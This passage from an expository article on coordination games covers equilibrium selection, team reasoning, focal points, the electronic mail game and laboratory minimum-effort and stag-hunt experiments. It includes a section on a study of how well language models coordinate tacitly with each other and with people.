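| **Player 1: b** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Player 1: c** | 2 | 0 | 3 |

All three matched outcomes are strict equilibria. If player 1 fears that player 2 will choose c, player 1 must be at least 60% confident that player 2 will choose a for a to be worth choosing. Player 2 needs the same confidence in a if it fears that player 1 will choose b. These probabilities sum to at least 1.2, so the equilibrium in which both choose a fails the test of Kajii and Morris, as do the other two. The best outcome is still robust, because it is the unique maximum of the shared payoff.

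Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023) tighten the definition in *Strict robustness to incomplete information*. In the nearby games of Kajii and Morris, players almost always know that their own payoffs are exactly the original ones. In the nearby games of the 2023 paper, players need only almost always believe that their payoffs are close to the original ones. In a game that always pays everyone zero, for example, every combination of actions is robust in the older sense, but none is strictly robust, because the slightest change in payoffs can make any action worse than another.

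Morris and colleagues proved that a unique maximum of the potential is strictly robust if the game is supermodular, which means roughly that the more others move in one direction, the more each player gains by moving that way too. The three-player game is supermodular because switching from A to B changes the payoff by −10 if neither of the others chooses B, by 4 if one does and by 5 if both do. For supermodular games with two actions per player, they also characterized strict robustness exactly, which implies that at most one equilibrium can be strictly robust. In the three-player game, that equilibrium is everyone choosing A. Whether the potential's maximum is strictly robust in games that are not supermodular remains open.

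### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 examines how a small doubt persists through a chain of messages. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. The version here has simpler payoffs and takes its players, Lizzi and Joanna, and its probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Conditions are bad with probability 0.51 and good with probability 0.49. Each player acts or holds back. If conditions are good and both act, each gains 2. A player who acts alone or in bad conditions loses 4, and a player who holds back gets 0.

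Lizzi learns the conditions. If they are good, her computer sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer automatically sends a confirmation, Lizzi's computer confirms that, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, conditions are bad and she holds back. If Joanna's has sent nothing, either conditions are bad (probability 0.51) or conditions are good but Lizzi's first message was lost (probability 0.49ε). Bad conditions are much more likely, so Joanna holds back too. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either her message was lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and Joanna's reply was lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. It is slightly more likely that Lizzi's message was lost. If ε is 1%, there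 is a 50.25% chance that Joanna received nothing and will hold back. Even if Joanna would act after receiving the message, Lizzi's expected payoff from acting is 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 4, or about −1.015. So Lizzi holds back, although she knows that conditions are good.

The same calculation applies to Joanna after one message, to Lizzi after two, and so on without end. Each player always thinks it slightly more likely than not that her last message was lost, and that the other player is therefore at the previous step and holds back. Even after a thousand messages, both players hold back, although both know that conditions are good and each knows that the other knows it, many times over.

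Suppose Lizzi and Joanna now share the losses as well, so both lose 4 if either acts alone or in bad conditions. Suppose also that Lizzi acts whenever conditions are good and Joanna acts whenever she has received at least one message. When Lizzi has sent one message and received no reply, acting still has an expected payoff of about −1.01. Her message arrived with probability 0.4975, and if it did, holding back leaves Joanna to act alone and both lose 4. Holding back therefore has an expected payoff of −0.4975 × 4, or −1.99, so Lizzi should act.

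Joanna should hold back if she gets no message, because conditions are almost certainly bad, and act if she gets one, because she knows that Lizzi will. The plan is an equilibrium whenever ε is below one third. If ε is 1%, the two act together 99% of the time when conditions are good.

When losses are shared, acting is exactly as risky for Lizzi as before, but holding back is now risky too, because she shares the loss if Joanna acts alone. In good conditions with private losses, a player loses 2 by deviating alone from (act, act) and 4 by deviating alone from (hold, hold), so holding back is risk-dominant by 16 to 4. With shared losses, these figures become 6 and 4, and acting is risk-dominant by 36 to 16.

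Sharing the losses makes coordination possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to hold back regardless of which messages arrive, a player who acts makes both lose 4, while one who holds back loses nothing. The players can therefore also remain in an equilibrium where neither ever acts.

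## Reasoning to the same choice: the Hi-Lo problem, team reasoning and focal points

The selection criteria in the previous section favor High in Hi-Lo, and people choose it too. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) cites an experiment in which almost everyone chose the better option. Explaining why a rational player should choose it is much harder. The criteria rank the equilibria but don't give an individual a reason to act on the ranking.

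The economist Michael Bacharach gave an everyday example of the Hi-Lo problem. A footballer can pass left or right to a teammate, who can run left or right to meet the ball. They are more likely to score on the left, and they cannot score if they choose different sides. Most people would say both should obviously go left, yet standard game theory provides no argument for that choice.

### Why the argument for High is circular

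An argument for High has these premises to work with:

1. Each player is rational, in the sense of choosing whichever action has the higher expected payoff given their beliefs about the other player.
2. The payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge. Both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on.
3. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, High has the higher expected payoff only for a player who thinks the other will choose High with probability above one third.

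To conclude from premise 3 that High is the right choice, player 1 needs grounds for thinking that player 2 is likely enough to choose High. But player 1 knows only that player 2 is rational and faces the same table. By premise 3, player 2 will choose High only if she has grounds for thinking the same of player 1. So each player has a reason to choose High if the other has one, but neither has one to start with.

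The same reasoning applies to Low, with a threshold of two thirds instead of one third. Common knowledge of rationality is therefore compatible with both (High, High) and (Low, Low).

Colman and colleagues point out that High is better for player 2 only if player 1 chooses it too. Arguing that player 2 will choose High because it is better for her therefore assumes that player 1 will choose High, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

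It doesn't help if the players care about each other, either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, concern for the other player can make cooperation individually rational, because it changes the payoffs. In Hi-Lo, the two players' payoffs are already the same, so any weighted average of them is the same too. For example, if a player gives 60% weight to their own payoff and 40% to the other's, the payoff when both choose High is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2, as before.

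Another approach is to assume that player 1 assigns a probability to player 2 choosing High. If that probability is 75%, High has an expected payoff of 1.5 and Low only 0.25. Colman and colleagues object that if player 1 could soundly reason to High this way, player 2 could work that out. She would then expect High and choose High for certain, so 75% was the wrong probability. The objection rules out every belief except certainty of High, certainty of Low and a one-third probability of High, which makes a player indifferent. These beliefs correspond to the game's three equilibria, so the players still have no way to choose among them.

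The same objection applies to the principle of insufficient reason, according to which a player who knows nothing about the other's choice should treat both actions as equally likely. High then earns 1 on average and Low ½, so the player chooses High. But the other player can reason the same way, in which case the two actions are not equally likely. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, call this use of the principle logically dubious, but add that it can be defended as a model of people with limited rationality.

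### Four ways out

Under Harsanyi and Selten's payoff-dominance principle, both players should choose High. Bardsley and Ule object that the principle is arbitrary because it assumes, without justification, that each player expects the other to choose High. The same objection applies to risk dominance and to maximizing the potential, which also select High.

Colman and Bacharach proposed the *Stackelberg heuristic* in 1997. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg's market model, in which one firm moves first and another observes the move before responding. A player using the heuristic chooses as if the other player will anticipate any choice and give the best reply. If I choose High, the other will reply with High and we get 2. If I choose Low, the other will reply with Low and we get 1, so I choose High.

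In Hi-Lo, however, neither player observes anything before choosing. Colman and colleagues describe the heuristic as evidential reasoning, in which each player treats their own choice as evidence about what the other will choose. That may be reasonable if the two think alike. But one choice can be good evidence about another without affecting it, and only effects count in standard decision theory. If player 2 is going to choose Low, player 1 gets nothing by choosing High.

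Level-k models avoid this circularity by adding a level-0 player, who doesn't reason strategically but chooses at random or picks whatever comes to mind. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. If level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose High because it earns 1 on average, compared with ½ for Low. Every higher level then chooses High too.

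The model's prediction depends entirely on how level-0 players choose. If they choose Low more than two thirds of the time, perhaps from habit, then level 1 chooses Low, and so do all the higher levels. The model may describe people well, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about rational players, because every player in it who reasons at all believes that the other player reasons less.

*Team reasoning* is the proposal that departs furthest from standard theory. Robert Sugden and Bacharach developed it in the 1990s, and Colman and colleagues trace it back to the philosophers David Hodgson and Donald Regan. Natalie Gold and Sugden later set it out as a theory of team agency. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other will do?" They look for the combination of actions that is best for the group and, if there is exactly one, carry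 out their own part of it. In Hi-Lo, that combination is (High, High), so each player chooses High. This avoids the circular reasoning because the player compares whole combinations of actions and doesn't first need to predict what the other will do.

Economists have been reluctant to accept this, since they usually assume that only individuals have aims and make choices. A more practical difficulty is that team reasoning works only if the other player does it too. In Bacharach's version, players consider how likely this is. Suppose each player reasons as a team member with probability ω and otherwise chooses Low. If team reasoners choose High, the expected payoff is 2ω² + (1 − ω)², and if they choose Low, it is 1. High is the better plan only if ω is above two thirds. If the players who don't reason as a team choose at random instead, High is the better plan for any ω above zero.

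So the question of what the other player will do becomes a question of how the other player thinks. Bardsley and Ule suggest a partial answer, based on psychologists' finding that people who share a common fate tend to identify with one another as a group. Players with identical payoffs share their fate completely, so if group identity triggers team reasoning, we would most expect to find it in common-payoff games.

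### Do people reason as a team?

Hi-Lo can't show which of these accounts is right, because they all predict High. Colman and colleagues therefore used games in which the best outcome for the group is not an equilibrium. They recruited 81 people, mostly undergraduates, through the University of Leicester and had them play five abstract games for money. This is one of the games, with payoffs in pounds.

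| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1: D** | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| **Player 1: E** | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (E, E), where each player gets £6. Both players get £8 at (C, C), but a player who expects C can earn £9 by switching to D. The other four games have the same general form. A majority chose C in all five games, between 53% and 57% in four of them and 86% in the other. Between 76% and 88% of the players who chose C expected their partner to choose it too. Those players were therefore giving up a pound they could have had by deviating, which is hard to explain if they cared only about their own payoff.

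This is evidence that people pursue joint outcomes, but weaker evidence for team reasoning. A player who wants the largest total payoff and expects the partner to choose C will choose C on individual grounds. In the game above, C then gives the pair £16 and D gives them £14, and C also gives the largest total in the other four games. Kindness alone could therefore explain these choices, although it doesn't help players coordinate in Hi-Lo.

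In the game with the 86% majority, C is also the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. It earns £7.33 on average, against £6.67 for E and £6 for D, so a level-1 player would choose it too. In another of the games, E pays more than C whatever the partner does, yet 54% chose C. Self-interested players at any level above zero would not do so, but kindness may explain the result. It is a standard explanation for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating also pays less whatever the partner does.

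The same people also chose between ways of dividing money in four short stories. In a story about collecting for charity with a friend, 59% took the option with the largest joint payoff and 35% took the one that paid them most. In a story about internet poker, these figures were 22% and 59%. The sums differed a little between the stories, but in both, choosing the largest joint payoff meant giving up £1 so that the other person got £2 or £3 more. Whether people think as a team seems to depend a good deal on how the situation is presented.

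Bardsley and Ule ruled out kindness as an explanation by going back to a common-payoff game. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both win that amount, and if they differ, both lose the larger of the two. Herbert Gintis had suggested this game and predicted that team reasoning would fail in it completely.

The best joint outcome is for both to choose 10. Against a partner who chooses at random, however, 10 is the worst choice. It wins 10 one time in ten and loses 10 the other nine times, for an average loss of 8. Choosing *k* against such a partner gives an average of

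(2.5*k* − 0.5*k*² − 55) / 10,

which is highest at 2 and 3, where the average loss is 5.2. Level-1 players should therefore choose 2 or 3. So should players at all higher levels, who expect 2s and 3s mixed with some random choices.

Forty-four people in Amsterdam played the game with another person, and 64% chose 10. Only 7% chose 2 or 3. When the same people played a version in which a computer picked the partner's number at random, only 14% chose 10. Evidently they did not expect a human partner to choose at random. They also responded poorly to the computer, most often choosing 1, which is never better than 2 on average.

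To test whether people choose 10 simply because it is a round number, Bardsley and Ule kept the numbers from 1 to 10 but changed the payoffs so that the best match was 7, 8 or 5, which players had to work out by arithmetic. Each game had a separate group of about 30 people, and 46% to 50% of them chose the best number. The level-k model's predictions matched only 7%, 4% and 25% of choices. Some players may still have doubted their partner. When paired with a computer that was certain to choose the best number, 35 players changed their choice, and 26 of them had chosen a lower number with a human partner.

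These results are hard to reconcile with a level-k model built on random choice. But they don't show that players reasoned as a team, because the Stackelberg heuristic and payoff dominance also predict the best match. About a third of the players in the first experiment chose something other than 10, and none of the theories explains most of those choices.

### When only the labels differ

Many common-payoff games have no High. If two people must name the same side of a coin to win a prize, matching on heads pays the same as matching on tails. The players cannot get stuck in a worse match, but they can easily fail to match. In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, perfectly rational players match with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* equally good options, so two people who must name the same number from 1 to 100 would succeed 1% of the time.

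People can coordinate without a prior agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had made no arrangement. The most common answer was Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an option a focal point. It has to stand out in a way that each person can expect the other to notice and use, but it need not offer a higher payoff than the alternatives or be anybody's favourite. What stands out depends on details missing from the payoff table, such as names, positions, maps and shared history.

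The philosopher David Lewis built an account of convention on this idea in 1969. He treated salience as a psychological tendency to pick what stands out when there is no better reason to choose. Precedent makes a past solution to the same problem stand out, so people tend to repeat it. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in a recurring coordination problem to which nearly everyone conforms, because they expect the others to conform and prefer to do so if the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked in the same way if everyone had followed it. Driving on the right is the usual example. In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Sugden traces many of the theory's key ideas to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* of 1739–40.

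Lewis's definition allows a convention to be worse than the alternative. A population that always chooses Low in Hi-Lo satisfies the definition, since each member prefers Low as long as the others choose it. Repeated play can establish a worse convention because precedent makes a solution stand out whether or not it was a good one.

Bacharach added that a player's options depend on how the player describes them. Suppose two players win a prize if they name the same car make from Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. If they see only four names, they can only pick at random. If both see their options as "the ordinary make" and "a luxury make", they always match when both pick the ordinary make, but only one time in three when each picks a luxury make at random. This description turns the game into a Hi-Lo game in which Ford is High. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal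 Points*, found that Ford was the most common choice.

### The odd one out

Redescribing the options can also lead players to an equilibrium with a lower payoff. Suppose there are four options. Matching on any of the first three gives each player 10, matching on the fourth gives each player 9, and a mismatch gives them nothing. The three 10s have no labels that both players can use to tell them apart. Each player can then choose "a 10", picking one at random, or "the 9".

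| Expected shared payoff | Player 2: a 10 | Player 2: the 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a 10** | 3.33 | 0 |
| **Player 1: the 9** | 0 | 9 |

The 9 is now a much better choice, because it is the only option of its kind. In the original game, (9, 9) is a strict equilibrium, but each of the three equilibria in which both players choose the *same* 10 Pareto-dominates it. According to Bardsley and Ule, people most often choose the 9.

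The players are right to choose the 9. Suppose each chooses it with probability *q* and otherwise picks a 10 at random. Their expected payoff is 9*q*² + (10/3)(1 − *q*)², which is highest at *q* = 1, so no plan that treats the three 10s alike can do better than 9. To get 10, they would need a way to single out one of the 10s, such as a mark that both could see. The repair crews in the first section had the same problem.

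The loss can be much larger than in this example. With *m* indistinguishable options that pay *H* and a single odd one that pays *h*, the odd one is the better choice whenever *h* is greater than *H*/*m*. If a hundred indistinguishable options pay 10, the players should prefer an odd one that pays 0.11. They would be sure of getting 0.11, but a shared label on one of the hundred would have let them coordinate on it and get 10, about ninety times as much.

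A rule that recommends the highest payoff doesn't predict the 9. A level-k model predicts it only if the level-0 player also uses the new description. If the level-0 player chooses at random among the four options, each 10 has an expected payoff of 2.5 and the 9 has 2.25, so the level-1 player picks a 10. If the level-0 player instead chooses at random between the two descriptions, "the 9" and "a 10", their expected payoffs are 4.5 and 1.67, so the level-1 player picks the 9.

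This flexibility has made experiments hard to interpret. Bardsley and Ule describe two studies in which players had to agree on a segment of a disc, and shading made one segment unique. Players behaved essentially the same way in both studies, but Blume and Gneezy took this as evidence for a level-k theory with redescribed options, while Crawford and colleagues took it as evidence for team reasoning.

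### Picking, guessing and coordinating

A better test is to find out what people would choose if they weren't trying to coordinate. If level-0 players pick a personal favourite, level-1 players should choose what they think others favour. The level-k explanation therefore requires that people trying to match choose the same things as people who are just picking, or who are guessing what others picked.

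In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) found that people who had to name the same number as a partner tended to say 1, even though 1 was not the most common answer among people who could name any number they liked. The players who said 1 were probably looking for a number that a rule could single out, such as "the first". In many other games, though, the answers that were popular among people with no partner to match explained the coordinating players' choices well.

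Bardsley and colleagues extended this approach in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants answered multiple-choice questions under one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what another participant picked, or try to choose the same option as a partner. The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, but the Nottingham one supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

To measure how well people matched, they used the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly selected participants gave the same answer. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

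Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

For example, if 40 of 50 people choose one option and the other 10 all choose another, the index is 0.67. The normalized index multiplies this by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. On a question with five options, perfect agreement scores 5 and the example above scores 3.37.

The average scores help explain why the results from the two sites supported different theories. In Nottingham, people scored 1.20 when picking, 1.98 when guessing and 2.18 when coordinating. Their guesses were nearly as concentrated as their choices when coordinating, so most of the agreement could have come from beliefs about what others like. In Amsterdam, people scored 1.12 when picking and only 1.27 when guessing, but 1.85 when coordinating. Participants there had little idea what others would pick but still coordinated, so they must have had some other way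 of choosing. People seem able to use both kinds of reasoning, and which one they use may depend on whether the options include an obvious favourite.

### Language models and the same questions

For *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave 14 questions from each site to more than 20 language models. The models received the three instructions in turn, with the partner described as "another LLM". The researchers ran each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The main analysis covers seven models with downloadable weights, released in 2024 and 2025: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. All matches on a question have the same payoff, so a low score here reflects miscoordination, not a worse equilibrium.

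The table compares people with the Llama and Qwen models. "Plain" is the original question, and "culture" is a version that asks the model to answer as someone from the relevant city.

| Normalized index | People | Llama, plain | Llama, culture | Qwen, plain | Qwen, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam: pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| **Amsterdam: guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
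| **Amsterdam: coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| **Nottingham: pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| **Nottingham: guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
| **Nottingham: coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

The models' biggest lead over people is in picking, where nobody is trying to match. This lead shows how little the models' answers vary and is only weak evidence of their ability to coordinate. People's scores rise sharply when they try to match a partner, while Llama's and Qwen's rise much less because they were already giving similar answers.

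The table also scores each family separately. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, people clearly did better than the models at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham questions. Models in the same family can agree on an answer and still disagree with models in other families. The pooled result is therefore more relevant to a team that combines different companies' models.

The models coordinated less well than people on some questions. Given five times of the week, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when merely picking.

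Aharon and colleagues ran the GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more effort brought no clear improvement and sometimes lowered scores. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in the list, which doesn't help the players coordinate when the partner may see the list in another order. On a question about years, where 2000 was the obvious odd one out, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. With the culture prompt and high effort, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. Both are reasons to single out a year, but a focal point has to rest on a reason the partner will think of too. Longer reasoning can produce more candidates without making it clearer which one the partner will choose.

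The culture prompt helped much more. With it, the pooled models matched or surpassed people at both sites. On the question about times of the week, the models chose Saturday night in nearly all cases, and their coordination score rose to 4.74 out of 5. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from culture itself, because the prompts also differ in whom the model has to match. The plain prompt described the partner as another language model, while the culture prompt for coordinating described both players as people from Nottingham or Amsterdam.

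A high score also doesn't mean that models would match *people*. On a question with four American states and the Canadian province of Ontario, people mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88 when coordinating. The culture prompt did not help the models on this question, but a prompt to choose the option most unlike the others raised their score to 2.86, because they then chose Ontario almost every time. Two such models would usually match each other, and two people would often match, but a model paired with a person would usually get nothing.

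Aharon and colleagues measured this more generally by mixing people's answers with answers from the larger GPT-oss model. With the plain prompt, the mixed group's normalized coordination index was lower than the people-only group's by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced the gap to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

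## What groups of people do in the laboratory

Most of the experiments described so far had two players who chose once. Teams are often larger, and their members choose repeatedly, so they can learn from each other but can also get stuck at a bad equilibrium. In the best-known experiment on such groups, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), the groups ended up at the worst of seven equilibria, although the best one was easy to identify.

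### Seven levels of effort

In each group, 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. They then learned the lowest effort in the group and chose again, for ten rounds. In each round a student earned, in dollars,

0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort) + 0.6.

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Everyone choosing the same effort level is a strict equilibrium, whatever the level, as in the two-person effort game in the first section. Moving up one level alone costs a player 10 cents, and moving down one level saves the player 10 cents but loses 20. In *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, Crawford (1997) compares the game to a faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone has arrived. All the members would like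 to start on time, but nobody wants to wait for the last one.

Effort 1 guarantees 70 cents, while effort 7 pays only 10 cents if anyone else chooses 1. A student who expects that either all the others will choose 7 or at least one will choose 1 should choose 7 over 1 only if the first case is more likely. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, this means each of the other 14 must choose 7 with a probability above 95%.

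*Coordination*, a set of lecture slides by Wang (2025), includes a table of round-by-round choices in seven groups, given as percentages and taken from a 2003 textbook by Colin Camerer.

| Effort chosen | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 31% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| **4 to 6** | 58% | 38% | 17% | 4% | 3% |
| **2 or 3** | 9% | 39% | 45% | 28% | 18% |
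| **1** | 2% | 14% | 35% | 65% | 72% |

Hardly any students chose effort 1 in the first round. But no group had a minimum above 4 in that round, so the students who chose 7 earned at most 70 cents, which they could have guaranteed themselves by choosing 1. By round five, the minimum was 1 in every group.

### When effort was free

In the experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues, players shared one payoff only in the treatment without a cost of effort. Everyone in a group then earned $0.60 plus $0.20 times the group's minimum choice, which comes to $2.00 if all choose 7 and $0.80 if anyone chooses 1. When effort had a cost, a student who chose 7 in a group with a minimum of 1 earned 60 cents less than a student who chose 1.

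The students had just played the ten rounds with costly effort. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 84% of them chose 7 in the first round without the cost, and 96% did so by the fifth. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84% were choosing 1. The students evidently understood the game and could find the best outcome, so Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the others would do.

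The game without the cost is an unusually easy case, so results from it don't show that people who share a payoff reliably escape bad equilibria. The game does have bad equilibria. Any combination in which at least two players tie for the lowest effort is one, since none of them can raise the minimum alone. But effort 7 is never worse than any other choice, whatever the others do, so players can leave a bad equilibrium one at a time without losing anything, as can the jurors who all vote "guilty". The game therefore doesn't test equilibria in which a player who deviates alone is worse off, such as (Low, Low) in Hi-Lo.

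The 96% is also a share of individuals, and a single low choice cuts everyone's pay. If each of 15 people independently chose 7 with 96% probability, all 15 would choose it only 54% of the time.

### Why pairs do better

Some of the same students then played the costly game in pairs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the students reached effort 7 within seven rounds, although effort in their large groups had just fallen to 1. Wang notes that a player who chose 7 first typically waited a couple of rounds for the partner to follow.

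Pairs who changed partners every round were less successful. Crawford describes their choices as drifting without a clear trend, while Wang's slides show them falling to 1. A player who keeps choosing 7 when the partner chooses lower gives up earnings to teach the partner to choose higher, and loses the benefit if the partner then moves on. *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's (2006) survey of coordination experiments, cites a stag hunt by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton in which this difference appeared even in the first round. 60% of players took the risky action in that round if they knew they would keep the same partner, compared with 30% if they knew they would not.

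Results from several minimum-effort experiments, again from Wang's slides, show how quickly success disappears as groups grow.

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 1 in round five | Minimum of 7 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 14% | 86% |
| 3 | 20 | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | 19 | 80% | 0% |
| 9 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 100% | 0% |

People started out about as cautiously in large groups as in small ones, with a median first choice of 4 or 5 at every size. But a large group is more likely to include someone who chooses low. If one person in ten chooses 1, a pair has a 19% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 15 has a 79% chance.

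The game's potential also changes with group size. With the cost included, the potential is 0.2 times the minimum effort minus 0.1 times the sum of all efforts, which equals (0.2 − 0.1*n*)*e* when all *n* players choose effort *e*. For two players this is zero at every effort level, so all the equilibria have the same potential. For three or more players it is highest at effort 1. Without the cost, the potential is just the shared payoff, which is highest at effort 7 for any group size. The private cost therefore reverses the ranking for large groups and produces a tie for pairs, which may be why the outcome in pairs depended so much on whether the partners stayed the same.

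Coordination also depends on who plays with whom. Siegfried Berninghaus, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser had people play a three-person game in which a risky action paid 90 if all three took it and 10 otherwise, while the safe action paid 80 or 60. In seven of eight fixed groups of three, everyone came to take the risky action. In another treatment, eight people formed a circle and each played with their two neighbours. Half began with the risky action, but by round 20 nobody was taking it. Each person still depended on only two others, but those two depended on other people in turn, so a cautious choice could spread around the circle.

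### Where a group starts

A year later the same three researchers changed one feature of the game. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil made pay depend on the group's median effort *M* instead of the minimum. In groups of nine, a player who chose *e* earned

0.1*M* − 0.05(*M* − *e*)² + 0.6.

If everyone chooses 7, each player again earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70, but payoffs now depend on the group's median choice, so one cautious person can no longer keep everyone's payoff low. In the main treatment, each group's first-round median was 4 or 5, and every group converged on its own first median and stayed there. By round ten, 53 of the 54 players were choosing 4 or 5, for about $1.00 or $1.10 a round, and nobody was choosing 7. Once eight players in a group choose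 the same number, the ninth cannot move the median and loses money by choosing anything else.

The first choices therefore decided the outcome, and two variants help to explain them. When the experimenters removed the extra pay for higher medians, so that all seven equilibria paid the same, first choices changed little. About three quarters were 4s and 5s, compared with 63% in the original game. In the other variant, higher medians still paid more, but anyone who missed the median got nothing. In the first round of this variant, 52% chose 7, compared with 15% in the original game. A middle choice is a hedge in the original game because a near miss costs little. When all misses are equally bad, hedging has no benefit, and people aim for the best match, as they do in Hi-Lo.

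The first median may persist because it became a precedent, but the economist Omar Al-Ubaydli points out that persistence can have another cause. Groups may differ in some lasting way, such as their members' attitudes to risk, that produces a low median in the first round and would produce one in every later round. Such a group would tend to return to the bad equilibrium even if it left.

Precedents from a different game, or from a smaller group, seem to be weaker. Nearly everyone chose 7 for several rounds without the effort cost, but this did not last once the cost returned. Camerer and Marc Knez merged pairs of three-person groups into groups of six, and in eight of ten cases the minimum was 1 five rounds later. In one of those eight, the original groups had minimums of 7 and 3. Roberto Weber had more success by starting with a small group and adding people slowly. According to Devetag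 and Ortmann, good precedents could last as the group grew if the newcomers knew its history. Money can also help a group move away from a bad precedent. When Camerer and Knez announced a bonus of 20 or 50 cents if everyone chose 7, 90% of players chose 7 in the next round, although 85% had just chosen 1 or 2.

### An action nobody should take

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross (1990) found a less obvious influence on which equilibrium people reach. They took a two-action game with a better and a worse equilibrium and added a third action that was dominated, meaning that another action always paid more. The game below has the same structure, but its numbers are invented.

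| Own payoff | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **B** | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and both choosing B is a better one. C always pays less than A, so a player who cares only about money should never choose it. But if both players chose C, they would get 6 each, more than at either equilibrium, and a cautious player may wonder whether the partner will try for that. If the player thinks the partner has more than a one in six chance of choosing C and will otherwise choose B, A is the better choice.

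In the experiments, the payoffs for the dominated action affected which equilibrium the players reached, and they did not always reach the better one. Yet Devetag and Ortmann report that players rarely chose the dominated action. In a common-payoff game, the best combination of actions is always an equilibrium, so both players choosing a dominated action could not be the best outcome. Doubt about what the other player will do could still push players towards the worse equilibrium, for instance if both lost heavily whenever one chose the action for the better equilibrium and the other chose the dominated action.

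### Is failure the rule or the exception?

In 1992, Cooper and his colleagues ran a plain stag hunt that paid each player 1,000 points if both hunted stag, 800 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag alone. In the last 11 rounds, both players hunted hare in 97% of the pairings and both hunted stag in none. These results and those from minimum-effort games led Camerer to write in his 2003 textbook that coordination failure is common.

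Devetag and Ortmann came to the opposite view, that coordination failure is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule". They do not dispute the early results, which several other laboratories had reproduced, but argue that many changes to the design make the failure go away. Small groups and fixed partners help, as do lower effort costs and a best equilibrium that pays much more than the safe choice. More rounds, with the pay per round scaled down so that experimenting costs less, also help, although not all groups in the study that tested this reached the best equilibrium. Letting players talk beforehand usually helps.

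The evidence on feedback is mixed. Showing players everyone's choices instead of only the minimum tends to help in small groups. In the large groups studied in 1990, Crawford thinks it made little difference, but Wang says it sped up the fall in players' choices.

In one of the most striking successes in the survey, an experiment by Frederick Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio, groups of eight people played 75 stag hunts with changing partners. The value of the safe action varied from round to round between nothing and the full value of a shared stag, and the action labels moved around, so nobody could just repeat what had worked before. When the safe action was worth more than half a stag, which makes it risk-dominant, players still chose stag 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% of the time in the last ten.

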